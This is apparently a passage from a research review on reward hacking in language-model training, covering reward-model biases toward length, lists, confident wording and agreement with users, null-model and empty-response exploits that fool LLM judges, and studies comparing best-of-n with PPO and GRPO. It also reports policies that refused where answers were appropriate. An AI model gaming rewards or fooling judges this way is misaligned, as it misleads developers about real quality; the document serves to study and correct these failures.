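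All five reward models penalized hedging. When a correct answer began with an expression of doubt, their accuracy at picking it over a wrong answer fell by an average of 22.6%. They also favoured a wrong answer without the doubt over the same answer with it. Confident wording is close to an ideal amortized exploit, because a policy can drop expressions of doubt from an answer on any subject, whether or not the answer is right. The evidence comes from questions with a single checkable answer, and the penalty may be weaker for open-ended advice.

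Liu, Miao and colleagues (2026), in *BiasReducer*, built a test from Chatbot Arena votes in which style conflicts with human preference. Five reward models picked the response that people preferred in 20% to 51% of pairs, where guessing would give 50%. Since the test collects difficult cases on purpose, these figures don't tell us how often such conflicts occur. The attempted repair is more informative. A reward model of this kind computes its score as a weighted sum, w·h, of the numbers h in its last layer. Liu, Miao and colleagues estimated a direction c in that layer that varies with an attribute such as length, and replaced the weights w with

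w − λ · (w·c / c·c) · c,

where λ sets how much of the dependence on c to remove. One such edit raised the accuracy of a reward model built on Mistral-7B from 20.3% to 51.7%. A large part of its error in these conflicts apparently lay along a single direction common to many prompts, which is what an amortized exploit needs. In another model the same kind of edit gained only six points.

These audits can only test features that someone thought to list. Wang, Arcuschin and Conmy (2026) searched more widely in *Automatically Finding Reward Model Biases* by having a language model propose candidate features and refine them repeatedly. They found that a leading open reward model often favours responses with redundant spacing or hallucinated content. Other rewarded features may be too diffuse to name. Fein and colleagues found that, in each of the five reward models they audited, the score correlated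 with how typical a text was of one particular language model's writing. The correlations were 0.2 to 0.4 in size, some positive and some negative.

A reward model's preferences also depend on the pretrained model it was built from. In *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) found that ten open reward models differed significantly in the human values they favoured. An exploit of one reward model may therefore fail on another.

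### Responses that score well whatever the question

In the extreme case, a response earns a high score regardless of the prompt. In *Cheating Automatic LLM Benchmarks*, Zheng, Pang and colleagues (2024) built a "null model" that returns the same text to every instruction and submitted it to three benchmarks judged by GPT-4. Its win rate on AlpacaEval 2.0 was 86.5%, compared with 57.5% for the best verified entry at the time. It also scored 83.0 on Arena-Hard-Auto and 9.55 out of 10 on MT-Bench. The 86.5% includes a correction meant to stop long answers from winning unfairly, which helped the null model because its response was short. Its uncorrected win rate was 76.9%.

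Constant responses containing only self-praise or a request for a high mark won less than 1% of the time on AlpacaEval. The successful text instead obscured where one response ended and another began. An automated search over a public set of instructions produced part of this text, which also worked on benchmark instructions not used in the search. So an exploit that works on nearly every prompt can exist. But Zheng and colleagues constructed theirs deliberately, using knowledge of how the benchmark presents responses to the judge. An ordinary base policy would have a negligible chance of sampling such a text, so the result provides little evidence about what reinforcement learning would discover.

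*One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes a simpler exploit that did emerge during training. The policy was learning to solve reasoning problems, and a judge, a language model with 72 billion parameters, accepted or rejected each solution after comparing it with a reference answer. In one run, response length fell below 30 tokens and the KL divergence from the base policy surged. The policy had stopped solving problems and was writing only stock openings of the kind that normally precede a solution, which the judge kept accepting. One would expect KL to surge when a policy comes to rely on a kind of response that was once rare.

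After this collapse, Zhao and colleagues tested ten such empty responses, some of which contained no words at all, on a range of judges and five sets of questions. On a set covering many subjects, the judges accepted them at these rates:

| Judge | Average over ten empty responses | Highest |
|---|---|---|
| LLaMA3-70B | 66.2% | 79.7% |
| Qwen2.5-72B (the judge in the collapsed run) | 51.4% | 70.5% |
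| GPT-4o | 10.4% | 28.9% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 9.0% | 15.7% |
| GPT-o1 | 0.9% | 3.4% |
| Claude 4 | 0.7% | 4.1% |

Unlike the reward models of standard RLHF, these judges give yes-or-no verdicts and have access to the reference answer. Even with that answer to compare against, they accepted empty responses, and the larger Qwen model accepted far more of them than the smaller one.

The fault was easy to repair. Zhao and colleagues cut 20,000 solutions down to their first sentences, labelled these fragments as wrong and added them to a judge's 160,000 existing training examples. A judge with 7 billion parameters then accepted almost none of the ten test responses on any of the five sets, although the added examples did not include those responses. Developers who know about a fault that a policy can exploit everywhere can correct it just as widely.

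### Bonuses that depend on the prompt or on the rest of the response

Confident wording seems to raise the score on nearly any factual question, and list structure on nearly any short one. The effect of length varies more. The leading reward model in the 2026 audit was among those that penalized padding in maths answers, but its scores correlated positively with length (0.27) across the varied prompts of RewardBench 2. That figure pools responses to different prompts, so it doesn't prove that the model rewards padding outside maths, but it does suggest that a maths test is a poor guide to other prompts. Best-of-n compares responses to a single prompt, and there the link was weak. Among 64 responses to the same open-ended request, the correlation between length and score averaged 0.10 in absolute value across the five reward models.

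Liu, Miao and colleagues choose their edits separately for each dataset because of such differences, and their ablations indicate that this improves accuracy. If a reward model favours padding in essays and penalizes it in maths, a trained policy might learn to pad only essays, or to pad both moderately, which suits neither.

The reward for agreeing with the user depends on what the user has said. Fein and colleagues took questions that each reward model could answer correctly and added a user's suggestion of a wrong answer. The reward models then favoured the wrong answer in 24% to 63% of cases. Linear corrections worked for length and hedging but not here, because they reduced agreement with users whether they were right or wrong. No fixed phrase gets this higher reward, since the wrong answer is different each time, but a policy could still learn to endorse whatever answer the user proposes.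 That rule would apply to new prompts as readily as a closing offer does.

The effect of other features may depend on the rest of the response. In *RewardExplainer*, He, Wu and colleagues (2026) had language models compare two responses with different scores and name behaviours that might explain the difference. The researchers then added each behaviour to the lower-scoring response and removed it from the higher-scoring one. For three reward models, only 35% to 38% of the behaviours that GPT-4o named moved the score as predicted in both directions. Language models that the researchers trained on the results of such tests reached 38% to 48%.

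Many of the failures are probably wrong guesses or clumsy rewrites. But for one reward model, about 10% of the features GPT-4o suggested raised the score when added but failed to lower it when removed, and another 8% lowered it when removed but failed to raise it when added. This pattern would appear if a feature's effect on the score depended on the rest of the response. Training is less likely to find exploits that depend on a combination of features. Two independent features that each occur in one response in 100 occur together in one in 10,000. If each slightly lowers the score on its own, training may make both rarer before the policy has produced them together often enough for training to reinforce the combination.

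### Away from the audited text

In a counterfactual audit, the rewriter supplies the feature, so the result doesn't depend on how often the base policy would produce it. Predicting which features the policy will learn in training would require measuring how often each one appears in the policy's own samples, as well as the bonus it receives. The audits described here report only the reward models' preferences.

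An audit also measures the score on ordinary text, whereas optimization moves toward unusual text. In an experiment from *From Curiosity to Caution*, best-of-n accuracy with an OpenAssistant reward model peaked at 17.3% on a set of hard reasoning problems and fell to 1.7% by n = 512. A second method, without using the reward model's score, selected the response whose internal features were easiest to predict for a small network trained on typical responses. It reached 22.1% accuracy at n = 512. The reward model's top choices among the 512 candidates were thus much worse than choices based on typicality alone, though its errors on ordinary responses might have looked tolerable.

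The same difficulty affects attempts to remove a bias. *Reward Bias Substitution* (Lamparth, Fein and colleagues, 2026) defines a reward model's reliance on a feature as the feature's coefficient in a linear regression of the score on all the features of interest, fitted to the audited responses. A common repair subtracts the length term from the score. This makes the length coefficient exactly zero on those responses, so a second audit of the same text is bound to find no reliance on length. Suppose a reward model gives one point per hundred words up to 300 words and two points per hundred beyond that. If the audited responses are all under 300 words, subtracting one point per hundred words removes all the length dependence the audit can detect. A policy that writes longer answers still gains one point for every hundred words past 300.

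Lamparth and colleagues prove that no measure computed only on audited text can distinguish a repair that removed a bias from one that shifted the policy onto another feature or overcorrected and lowered true quality. This holds even if the auditor knows the true reward of every audited response. None of the 30 published repair efforts they surveyed reported enough evidence to make this distinction. When they trained a policy with a penalty on length, its answers became shorter but overconfident and less accurate on open-ended factual questions. They recommend that developers optimize at least two different policies against the repaired reward, by best-of-n or training, and measure how length, confidence and sycophancy change in the resulting responses.

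## Length, formatting, hedging and confidence during training

An audit can show that a reward model favours a feature, but not that a policy will adopt it. To find that out, researchers have to train the policy and then measure the feature in its answers to many prompts, preferably ones it did not train on. They have tracked length most often, because tokens (the words and word fragments that language models read and write) are easy to count.

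### Longer answers after PPO

In *A Long Way to Go*, Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023) ran PPO on three datasets of helpfulness preferences. WebGPT contains long-form questions with answers that people compared. Stack contains technical questions from StackExchange, with preferences inferred from upvotes. In RLCD, a language model wrote both responses in each pair, with prompts designed to make one better than the other, so no person chose between them. For each dataset, the researchers trained a reward model and a policy, both built on Llama with 7 billion parameters, and compared answers to 500 held-out prompts before and after PPO.

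| | WebGPT | Stack | RLCD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean length before PPO (tokens) | 100 | 203 | 59 |
| Mean length after PPO | 230 | 257 | 94 |
| Total gain in reward | 0.82 | 0.89 | 0.94 |
| Gain among answers of similar length | 0.02 | 0.48 | 0.25 |
| Share of the total | 2.0% | 53.4% | 27.2% |

The held-out prompts came from the same datasets as the training prompts, so the habit extended at least to new but similar questions. The WebGPT policy could write at most 156 tokens during training. When the limit was 256 at test time, its answers averaged 230 tokens, so the policy had apparently learned to keep writing rather than aim for a particular length.

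For the last two rows of the table, Singhal and colleagues tested where the extra reward came from. They sorted the answers into length bands 20 tokens wide and compared the average reward in each band before and after PPO. On WebGPT, answers in the same band scored barely higher after training, and about 98% of the gain came from the shift into longer bands. Better writing at a given length was therefore not the main source of the higher score. The extra tokens may still have been useful, since longer answers can also contain more information.

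One weakness of the WebGPT figure is that few answers after PPO were as short as those before it, so most length bands held many answers of one kind and few of the other. Singhal and colleagues therefore repeated the run with a KL penalty three times as strong. The average answer grew only to 120 tokens, and the reward rose by 0.20 instead of 0.82. Only 15% of that gain came from within bands, so length still accounted for most of it. The within-band share for Stack is higher partly because its answers were already close to the length limit.

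### A reward for length alone

Singhal and colleagues then replaced the learned reward model with the formula

1 − |length/L − 1|,

which is highest at a target length L and falls on either side of it. They set L to 156 tokens for WebGPT, 250 for Stack and 120 for RLCD. A panel of twelve simulated annotators, all prompted OpenAI models, compared the resulting answers with the base policy's. The table gives each method's win rate, with its mean length in tokens in brackets.

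| | WebGPT | Stack | RLCD |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO, learned reward | 58% (230) | 58% (257) | 63% (94) |
| PPO, length reward | 56% (118) | 59% (252) | 64% (98) |
| PPO, length reward, no KL penalty | 53% (167) | 58% (248) | 51% (163) |
| Longest of 8 base-policy samples | 48% (141) | 57% (249) | 52% (117) |

The length reward did about as well as the learned reward, so a win rate of this size over the base policy is poor evidence that the policy learned anything during PPO about human preferences beyond length.

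Training for length must have changed more than the length of the answers, because the simulated annotators did not simply prefer longer ones. Choosing the longest of eight samples, which is best-of-8 with length as the proxy, gave longer answers on WebGPT and RLCD than the length-trained policy did, but barely matched or beat the base policy. Singhal and colleagues suspect that the KL penalty discouraged repetitive text and so pushed the policy toward more descriptive answers. Without the penalty, the RLCD answers grew much longer and lost nearly all of their advantage.

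A reward for length can fail more visibly. *Chart-RVR* (2025), which trains models to explain how they read charts, reports that some policies filled the required length with line breaks or repeated text, and that training could then collapse permanently. Its remedy was to give half the reward at 100 tokens and the rest only above a higher threshold, with no reward for long runs of line breaks.

Answers can also grow longer when the reward has no term for length. *Diagnosing and Correcting Reward Hacking in Verifiable Instruction Following* (2026) describes a run in which a program checked whether each response met the prompt's constraints. Responses that passed earned a bonus for being probable under the base policy, averaged per token, which was meant to keep them relevant to the request. Repetitive text is highly predictable, so the policy exploited the bonus by repeating itself, and its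 responses grew longer as a result. Average length rose from 485 to 1,677 tokens, the share of distinct two-token sequences fell from 0.71 to 0.18, and the quality rating dropped from 3.98 to 1.91.

### How much of the growth was an exploit

Singhal and colleagues' results with learned reward models were more mixed. On WebGPT, normalizing the rewards with a running mean and standard deviation kept answers to an average of 128 tokens, compared with 230 for standard PPO. Simulated annotators preferred the shorter answers 49% of the time, so the extra hundred tokens made almost no difference to their preferences. On RLCD, the same change cut the average from 94 tokens to 82, and the shorter answers won only 41% of comparisons. Some of the added length on RLCD may have improved the answers, or the annotators may share the reward model's bias toward longer answers.

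In one of the printed examples, the prompt is a multiple-choice question about which mixture a strong magnet will separate. The base policy picked paper cups and plastic cups. After PPO, the policy correctly picked iron nails and aluminium nails, but its answer also discussed every other option at length and included the claim that the magnetic force between the two metals drives them apart. This answer is better than the base policy's, but most of its extra length is padding.

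Two of the three printed Stack answers also gained bold headings after PPO, while the base policy's versions had plain numbered points. Singhal and colleagues didn't count headings or lists, so these examples only suggest that PPO changed formatting. Such a change would fit the strong preference for list structure that auditors have found in reward models.

PPO does not lengthen answers under every reward. Singhal and colleagues also trained a policy against a reward model for harmlessness, and the policy's answers did not become longer. That reward model's scores had a correlation of about −0.3 with length. A refusal is often both short and harmless. For the three helpfulness reward models, the correlation between score and length among eight answers to the same prompt was between 0.55 and 0.72, although the longer answer was preferred in only 56% to 63% of the training pairs.

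Changing those pairs sometimes stopped training from making answers longer. Singhal and colleagues discarded comparisons until preferred answers were longer than rejected ones as often, and by as much, as they were shorter. With a reward model trained on the balanced Stack data, PPO produced answers averaging 148 tokens, shorter than the base policy's 203, and the annotators preferred them to standard PPO's in 57% of comparisons. So the longer Stack answers were not necessary for quality. On RLCD, balancing hardly changed the reward model's correlation with length. On WebGPT, it lowered the reward model's accuracy from 61.5% to 52.6%, close to guessing, which suggests that the original had learned little besides length from those comparisons.

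### Newer models and reward models

The Llama policies of 2023 and their reward models were weak. In *Tackling Length Inflation Without Trade-offs*, Li, Lou and colleagues (2026) trained two Qwen3 models for 400 steps of GRPO against Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B, a reward model from 2025. They took the training prompts from a public set of Chatbot Arena conversations and tested the policies on two other prompt collections, Arena-Hard-Auto and AlpacaEval.

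| | Arena-Hard-Auto score | Tokens | AlpacaEval win rate, length-controlled | Tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B before training | 66.6 | 1,139 | 40.1 | 737 |
| after GRPO | 85.8 | 2,374 | 33.9 | 1,993 |
| after GRPO with length rescaling | 85.9 | 1,377 | 44.1 | 859 |
| Qwen3-8B before training | 77.2 | 1,171 | 50.2 | 778 |
| after GRPO | 90.6 | 2,343 | 53.5 | 1,670 |
| after GRPO with length rescaling | 92.8 | 1,178 | 55.8 | 765 |

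GRPO at least doubled the length of answers on both benchmarks. The AlpacaEval scores are statistically corrected to estimate how often a model would win if its answers were as long as its opponent's. According to *Brevity is the Soul of Inference Efficiency* (2026), this correction raises the benchmark's agreement with Chatbot Arena from 0.94 to 0.98. The smaller model's corrected AlpacaEval score fell, although its uncorrected Arena-Hard-Auto score rose by 19 points. The larger model improved on both benchmarks.

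The runs with length rescaling multiplied each reward by 1/(1 + α·ℓ/ℓ̄), where ℓ is the response's length and ℓ̄ is the average length of the responses sampled for the same prompt. Their answers were much shorter than those from ordinary GRPO but scored at least as well, so any real improvement in the larger model did not depend on the extra length.

With α at 0.00133, the correction lowered the reward of a response twice the average length by only about 0.13% relative to an average one. GRPO divides differences in reward by the spread of rewards within the group, so when all eight responses to a prompt have nearly equal scores, a very small difference can determine which ones it reinforces. This would also explain how a slight preference for length can have a large effect late in training.

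This reward model's preference for length looks slight in a best-of-n setting. Lamparth and colleagues used it to score 64 responses to each of several hundred AlpacaEval prompts, and found an average correlation of 0.13 between score and length among responses to the same prompt. The responses came from a small Llama model, so the correlation may differ for Qwen3's answers. Still, someone choosing among a few samples would see little sign of a preference that, averaged over many prompts, could push training toward answers twice as long.

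GRPO may also contribute to the growth. *Beyond Passing Tests* (2026), a review of work on the quality of generated code, cites a finding that the algorithm lengthens outputs, especially wrong ones. The original version of GRPO divides each response's contribution to the update by its length, so a poor answer of 1,000 tokens is penalized less per token than a poor answer of 100. Li, Lou and colleagues' formula omits this division, so this bias may not explain their longer answers.

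Their maths results also suggest that the algorithm isn't the full explanation. They used GRPO to train a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model with rewards for correct answers and no learned reward model. Its solutions became 25% longer on MATH500 but 16% shorter on the harder problems of the 2024 AIME, a school mathematics competition. The maths and chat results come from different models and tasks, so comparing them can't show how much of the growth in chat response length comes from the reward model.

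Lamparth and colleagues used the same reward model and algorithm to train a 3-billion-parameter Llama policy, and its answers grew only from 192 to 204 tokens without a length penalty. However, they limited answers to 256 tokens during training, while Li, Lou and colleagues allowed 4,096, and their KL penalty was 20 times as strong. A preference for length can appear harmless in a short training run with a low token limit.

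### Length under rubrics and verifiers

Some developers replace the reward model with a language model that checks responses against a list of requirements, called a rubric. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports that responses grew from 2,086 to 5,778 characters over a training run, and from 2,067 to 3,444 on questions about health. Across 500 prompts and eight checkpoints, longer responses met more of the requirements for something to be present, but length had essentially no relationship with whether responses met the requirements for something to be absent.

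A policy that adds relevant points to satisfy a rubric is partly doing what its developers wanted. But each added claim may be false, and the paper reports trends in factual accuracy consistent with that. If most rubric items reward including something, an extra sentence may earn credit more often than its errors are penalized. The paper describes these patterns as correlational, so they don't establish that the rubric's design caused the growth in length.

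*A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) found an even larger drift. On PRBench, a benchmark that includes finance questions, average responses approached the 5,000-token limit with every training verifier. By the end of training, the limit cut off between 35% and 96% of responses. The runs had no effective KL penalty. The results don't show whether the added text was useful elaboration or an exploit, and truncated answers are hard to judge in any case. In one other run, response length fell from 808 tokens at step 9 to about one token by step 49, and results fell below the untrained model's.

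### Why length comes first

Direct alignment methods train a policy on recorded comparisons without a separate reward model. The best known, direct preference optimization (DPO), raises the probability of each preferred response relative to the rejected one, measuring both against the base policy's probabilities. DPO uses no reinforcement learning and no new samples from the policy, so a rare trick can't become more common by being repeatedly sampled and reinforced. DPO can directly promote only what is already in the recorded responses.

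A policy evidently doesn't need its own exploration to learn to write longer answers. In Singhal and colleagues' tests, DPO increased the average answer from 100 to 164 tokens on WebGPT, from 203 to 248 on Stack and from 59 to 68 on RLCD. The increases were smaller than under PPO.

Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, examined when this dependence on length is strongest. They used DPO and two related methods to train models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters to summarize Reddit posts, under seven strengths of the KL constraint. They then sampled summaries for held-out prompts and calculated

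log [π(y | x) / π₀(y | x)],

where π is the trained policy and π₀ the base policy. This number is large for responses that training has made much more likely. A linear regression on length gave the share of its variation that length can account for. The share was higher for the 1-billion-parameter model than for the larger ones, and at every size it was higher when the KL budget was small.

Rafailov and colleagues propose that a model whose capacity is limited by its size or a tight KL budget relies more on simple features. Updates that favour length add up across prompts, as they did for the closing offer, even if the longer response wins only slightly more often than it loses. Learning to favour accurate summaries requires the model to represent each post's content, and a small network may not represent the difference in accuracy at all. Wang and colleagues similarly argue that compressing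 a reward model's assessment into a single score preserves length more easily than an idea such as conciseness.

A tight budget should favour whatever the policy learns first, because the policy can't move far enough to learn much else. At the regularized optimum, though, the logarithm above equals the reward divided by β, minus a constant for each prompt. For a fixed set of responses to one prompt, changing β rescales the logarithm without changing the share of its variation that length explains. The effect that Rafailov and colleagues observed must therefore come from how the networks learn or from which responses each policy samples.

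Reliance on length is greater at small KL budgets, but the harm isn't necessarily greatest there. GPT-4's preference for the policies' summaries typically rose with the budget and then fell. Length may still contribute to the decline, because its total effect can grow even as it explains a smaller share of the variation. But when Rafailov and colleagues added a length correction to the objective, the decline remained and may have become worse. At small budgets, the corrected model also did worse than the uncorrected one, even though its win rate was higher after adjusting for length. Longer summaries may have been somewhat better at those budgets, or GPT-4 may just have preferred them.

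### Hedging

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) contains an early report of learned hedging. InstructGPT, OpenAI's instruction-following model, sometimes answered a simple question by saying it had no single answer and listing several, even when the context made one answer fairly clear. The researchers had told labellers to reward epistemic humility, meaning openness about what one doesn't know. They suspected that labellers had therefore favoured hedged answers and that the reward model had learned this preference.

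Hedging improves a response when the answer is uncertain. It becomes an exploit when a policy learns to hedge regardless of the question, because expressing doubt raises the score even when the answer is clear. Ouyang and colleagues suspected that their models hedged too much partly because labelers were instructed to reward epistemic humility. They gave examples but did not train a model without that instruction, so the explanation is plausible but untested. The newer reward models that Fein and colleagues audited penalize expressions of doubt, so training against one of them would be more likely to remove hedges than to add them.

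Hedging can also raise the reward when no labeller values humility. *CoRe* (2026) describes a policy that rewrites users' queries for a video search engine. The reward depended on how well the rewritten query matched videos users had clicked, compared with videos they had ignored. In a pilot run, the policy learned to append clauses naming several things the user might have meant. The relevance model gave slightly higher scores to queries that shared more words with a video, and the clicked videos covered more topics than the ignored ones, so vaguer queries earned more reward.

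The problem did not show up in the reward-like metrics. The system also scored only the beginning of each rewrite, up to a fixed number of tokens, so any text past that limit did not affect the score. The developers added one penalty for length within the limit and another for exceeding it. The policy was hedging about what the user wanted, which is different from admitting uncertainty about a fact, but either habit can raise the score on many unrelated inputs.

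### Confidence when length becomes expensive

Penalizing length can change how confidently a policy answers. Lamparth and colleagues trained Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct with GRPO for 600 steps on prompts from UltraFeedback, a general collection of instructions. They subtracted λ points from the reward for every 100 response tokens, with λ set to 0, 4 or 8, and trained four policies with different random seeds at each setting.

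They tested the policies on 1,000 factual questions from TriviaQA, which was separate from the training data. For each question, the policy gave an answer and estimated the probability that the answer was right. Another language model judged each answer against the reference answer.

| | Base policy | λ = 0 | λ = 4 | λ = 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean length on held-out UltraFeedback prompts (tokens) | 192 | 204 | 188 | 170 |
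| Mean stated confidence | 0.81 | 0.80 | 0.82 | 0.84 |
| TriviaQA accuracy | 0.56 | 0.56 | 0.52 | 0.41 |
| Chance that a correct answer has higher stated confidence than a wrong one | 0.71 | 0.72 | 0.71 | 0.65 |
| Accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice test | 0.60 | 0.61 | 0.61 | 0.62 |

At λ = 8, the policies were slightly more confident and much less accurate than the base policy. Their accuracy on the multiple-choice test held steady, so they had not lost ability in general. Without the penalty, confidence and accuracy stayed at the base policy's level, so 600 steps of GRPO against this reward model alone were not enough to cause this change.

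The gap between stated confidence and accuracy widened from 0.24 to 0.43. The fall in accuracy accounts for 0.15 of that increase and the rise in confidence for only 0.04, so "overconfident" is correct but can give the wrong impression of how much confidence rose. The 95% interval for accuracy at λ = 8 runs from 0.29 to 0.52, which is too wide to come from the sampling of questions alone and suggests that the four policies differed considerably. The changes at λ = 4 were at or near the limit of what four seeds can detect.

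Lamparth and colleagues interpret the result as one exploit replacing another. Reward models tend to favour confident wording, and a length penalty further encourages the policy to leave out qualifications. But they did not measure whether the reward model gave the more confident responses higher scores during training, so it is untested whether the extra confidence earned any reward, as the definition of an exploit requires. A policy's numerical estimate of its own accuracy is also not the same as an assertive tone. They did not count refusals to answer either, though they think refusals are unlikely to explain the drop. The experiment does show that training with the penalty changed behaviour on questions the policies had not seen.

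There is weaker evidence that RLHF makes models more assertive when training doesn't include a length penalty. Lamparth and colleagues cite a 2024 comparison by Hosking and colleagues in which people rated the outputs of models trained with RLHF as more assertive than those of models trained on fixed preference data. The models also differed in their base models and training data, so the training method may not explain the difference in assertiveness.

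A length penalty doesn't always lead to confidence, either. Lamparth and colleagues also report that Miao and colleagues (2025) applied Singhal and colleagues' length penalty to three newer models with a different reward model. GPT-4's preference for the resulting policy still declined late in training. Miao and colleagues faulted its responses for being too cautious and refusing when an answer would have been appropriate.

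## Best-of-n and reinforcement learning against the same reward model

A habit that grows during training might also have appeared under best-of-n. For example, best-of-n can also favour length if the base policy writes enough long answers. Ichihara, Jinnai and colleagues (2025) found in *Evaluation of Best-of-N Sampling Strategies for Language Model Alignment* that best-of-n with a simple length penalty did at least as well as more elaborate corrections, which suggests that ordinary best-of-n does favour longer answers. To find out what training adds, researchers need to apply both methods to the same base policy and reward model, and count the same features in the responses. The studies below each do part of this.

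### Gold reward under the two methods

The best-known comparison is by Gao and colleagues. For their policies, they fine-tuned GPT-3 models, mostly with 1.2 billion parameters, on the demonstrations written for InstructGPT. A 6-billion-parameter gold reward model labelled the training data for the proxy reward models and gave the final scores. They drew up to 60,000 responses per prompt for best-of-n and used PPO for reinforcement learning, without a KL penalty in most runs.

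Under both methods, gold reward rose and then fell. Writing d for the square root of the KL divergence from the base policy, they fitted these curves:

- best-of-n: gold reward = d(α − βd)
- reinforcement learning: gold reward = d(α − β log d)

Each method has its own α and β, which also depend on the reward model. A larger α makes the early rise steeper, and a larger β makes the gains turn into losses sooner. The best-of-n curve peaks at d = α/(2β), and the reinforcement learning curve peaks at d = exp(α/β − 1). For both methods, β fell smoothly as the proxy grew.

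Gao and colleagues chose these formulas to fit the data rather than deriving them from theory. The reinforcement learning formula has infinite slope at d = 0, so it can't be right for very small changes. They settled on the best-of-n formula after seeing results up to n = 1,000 (about 6 nats), and it then correctly predicted the results up to n = 60,000 (about 10 nats).

The curves average over many prompts, and results for single prompts are much messier. For the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?", best-of-10 with a 12-million-parameter proxy returned "A sponge". Best-of-100 returned a sentence about tornadoes, which had a much lower gold score. Best-of-30,000 returned a sentence about potholes, which the gold model scored above "A sponge". Khalaf and colleagues compare this kind of error to the winner's curse in auctions, where the highest bidder tends to be someone who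 has overestimated the item's value. The tornado sentence looks like a prompt-specific exploit, since it would help with few other questions. But every response selected from n = 100 upwards is a one-sentence definition, and a proxy that overrates definitions would reward them on many prompts, so one riddle isn't enough to determine whether the exploit is prompt-specific.

At equal KL, reinforcement learning was less far along its curve than best-of-n, during both the rise and the fall. KL also grows much faster under reinforcement learning. In PPO without a KL penalty, KL grew roughly with the square of the number of steps, so training twice as long about doubled d. Best-of-n needs about 4,200 samples per prompt to double d from its value at n = 16.

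The two methods look much more alike when gold reward is plotted against proxy reward. Reinforcement learning still starts with a larger gap between the two rewards, meaning that it needs a higher proxy reward than best-of-n to reach the same gold reward, but it then peaks at a higher gold reward.

### How much of this amortized exploits could explain

Amortized exploits would be one reason for the higher KL. A policy that relies on features that carry over between prompts has less variation in reward to exploit than a search that can pick any response that happens to score well. In the earlier invented example that split the reward model's error, such a policy would need about 5.2 nats to gain the 1.77 points that best-of-16 gains with 1.83 nats.

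KL can also grow for reasons unrelated to the reward model's faults. A trained policy may converge to a single wording for each answer, while best-of-n keeps much of the base policy's variety. If the base policy gives each token of a 100-token answer a probability of one half, always producing that answer gives a KL of about 69 nats, whether or not the answer contains an exploit. Without a KL penalty, the objective doesn't discourage this loss of variety. The higher KL is therefore weak evidence of amortized exploits.

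With these reward models, the trained policy and best-of-n search had similar gold reward at the same proxy reward. This counts against a strong version of the argument, in which training finds far worse errors than search does, because the trained policy should then have had far lower gold reward. But the two methods can make different errors and still have similar averages. A policy that adds a useless closing offer to every answer could easily have the same mean scores as a search that returns a different false statement on each prompt.

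The larger initial gap fits the idea that training picks up simple surface features first, because they slightly raise the reward in every batch. The peak may be higher because the policy later learns real improvements that also carry over between prompts, while the reward model's idiosyncratic errors average out across the batch. Best-of-n can't benefit from this averaging, and it can only choose among n samples from the base policy.

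Another possibility, raised earlier, is that the gold model shares some of the proxy's faults, such as a preference for length. Reinforcement learning would then peak higher partly because it exploited the gold model too. Gao and colleagues mention that they saw optimized policies write very long answers where short ones would have been better, but this was in other experiments with the InstructGPT setup.

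They did not identify which features the policies exploited in the runs that produced the curves. Counting lists, words and hedges in both sets of responses at equal proxy reward would do much to distinguish these explanations, and would require no human labels.

Gao and colleagues also tried policies with 1.2 and 6 billion parameters and found nearly the same gap between proxy and gold reward, with peaks at nearly the same KL. If larger networks spread an exploit across prompts more readily, the larger policy should have done worse. There was no sign of that, though they tested only two sizes. Adding a KL penalty raised the proxy reward at a given KL without measurably improving the gold reward, so the penalty worked like early stopping. They warn that this could depend on their training settings.

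### Lists, length and copied text

In *Helping or Herding?*, Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) did look at particular features, and they applied both best-of-n and reinforcement learning to the same reward models. They mainly studied ensembles, which combine the scores of several reward models in the hope that the models make different mistakes. For each task and model size, they trained 25 reward models from five pretrained networks that differed only in their random seed. The tasks included summarizing Reddit posts (TL;DR) and replying helpfully in a dialogue (Helpfulness). They ran best-of-n with up to 64 samples for summaries and 32 for dialogue, and PPO with several strengths of KL penalty.

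The best-of-n results give a rough idea of how much of the gain depends on the particular reward model. With the largest models on TL;DR, the average score at n = 64 was 2.21 points above the average at n = 1, according to the reward model that did the selecting. Reward models built from differently seeded networks put the gain at 1.68 points. So about a quarter of the gain came from preferences that other reward models didn't share. The rest includes both real quality and any errors that all these models have in common. (This is a different split from the one between shared and idiosyncratic error, which concerns prompts. A single reward model's odd liking for closing offers would still be a shared error in that sense, because it would apply to many prompts.)

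Eisenstein and colleagues used a larger reward model as the gold standard for both methods. Its average scores for responses optimized against a single reward model were as follows:

| Task and size of reward model | Best-of-n (n = 64 or 32) | PPO, best penalty setting | PPO, weakest penalty tried |
|---|---|---|---|
| TL;DR, 220 million | −0.24 | −0.40 | −1.78 |
| TL;DR, 770 million | 0.28 | 1.51 | 1.43 |
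| TL;DR, 3 billion | 0.59 | 1.73 | 1.73 |
| Helpfulness, 220 million | 0.60 | 1.43 | −0.35 |
| Helpfulness, 770 million | 0.73 | 1.83 | 1.51 |
| Helpfulness, 3 billion | 0.81 | 2.32 | 2.25 |

Testing the smallest TL;DR reward model with best-of-64 would have raised little concern, since the selected summaries beat the base policy's on 68.5% of prompts. But PPO against the same model with a weak penalty ended at −1.78, well below the −0.97 of the most heavily penalized run, which should have stayed closest to the base policy. With the larger reward models, best-of-n instead underestimated PPO, showing much less improvement than PPO later achieved. Eisenstein and colleagues attribute the collapses to PPO's much higher KL, an explanation that doesn't require amortized exploits but doesn't rule them out.

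The table probably overstates PPO's lead, because the larger reward model was trained on the same preference data as the smaller ones and may share their errors. When the researchers instead used PaLM-2, a language model not trained on this data, to compare the responses, they found more reward hacking under PPO, with win rates that fell as KL rose.

They then identified five changes in the PPO policies' writing. The summaries of Reddit posts became longer and copied more from the post. Under a different reward for factual accuracy, summaries of news articles became shorter and contained fewer numbers, presumably because summaries with less information are less likely to contain errors. In the dialogue task, the share of replies containing a list rose to about 50%, compared with roughly 8% of both preferred and rejected replies in the preference data.

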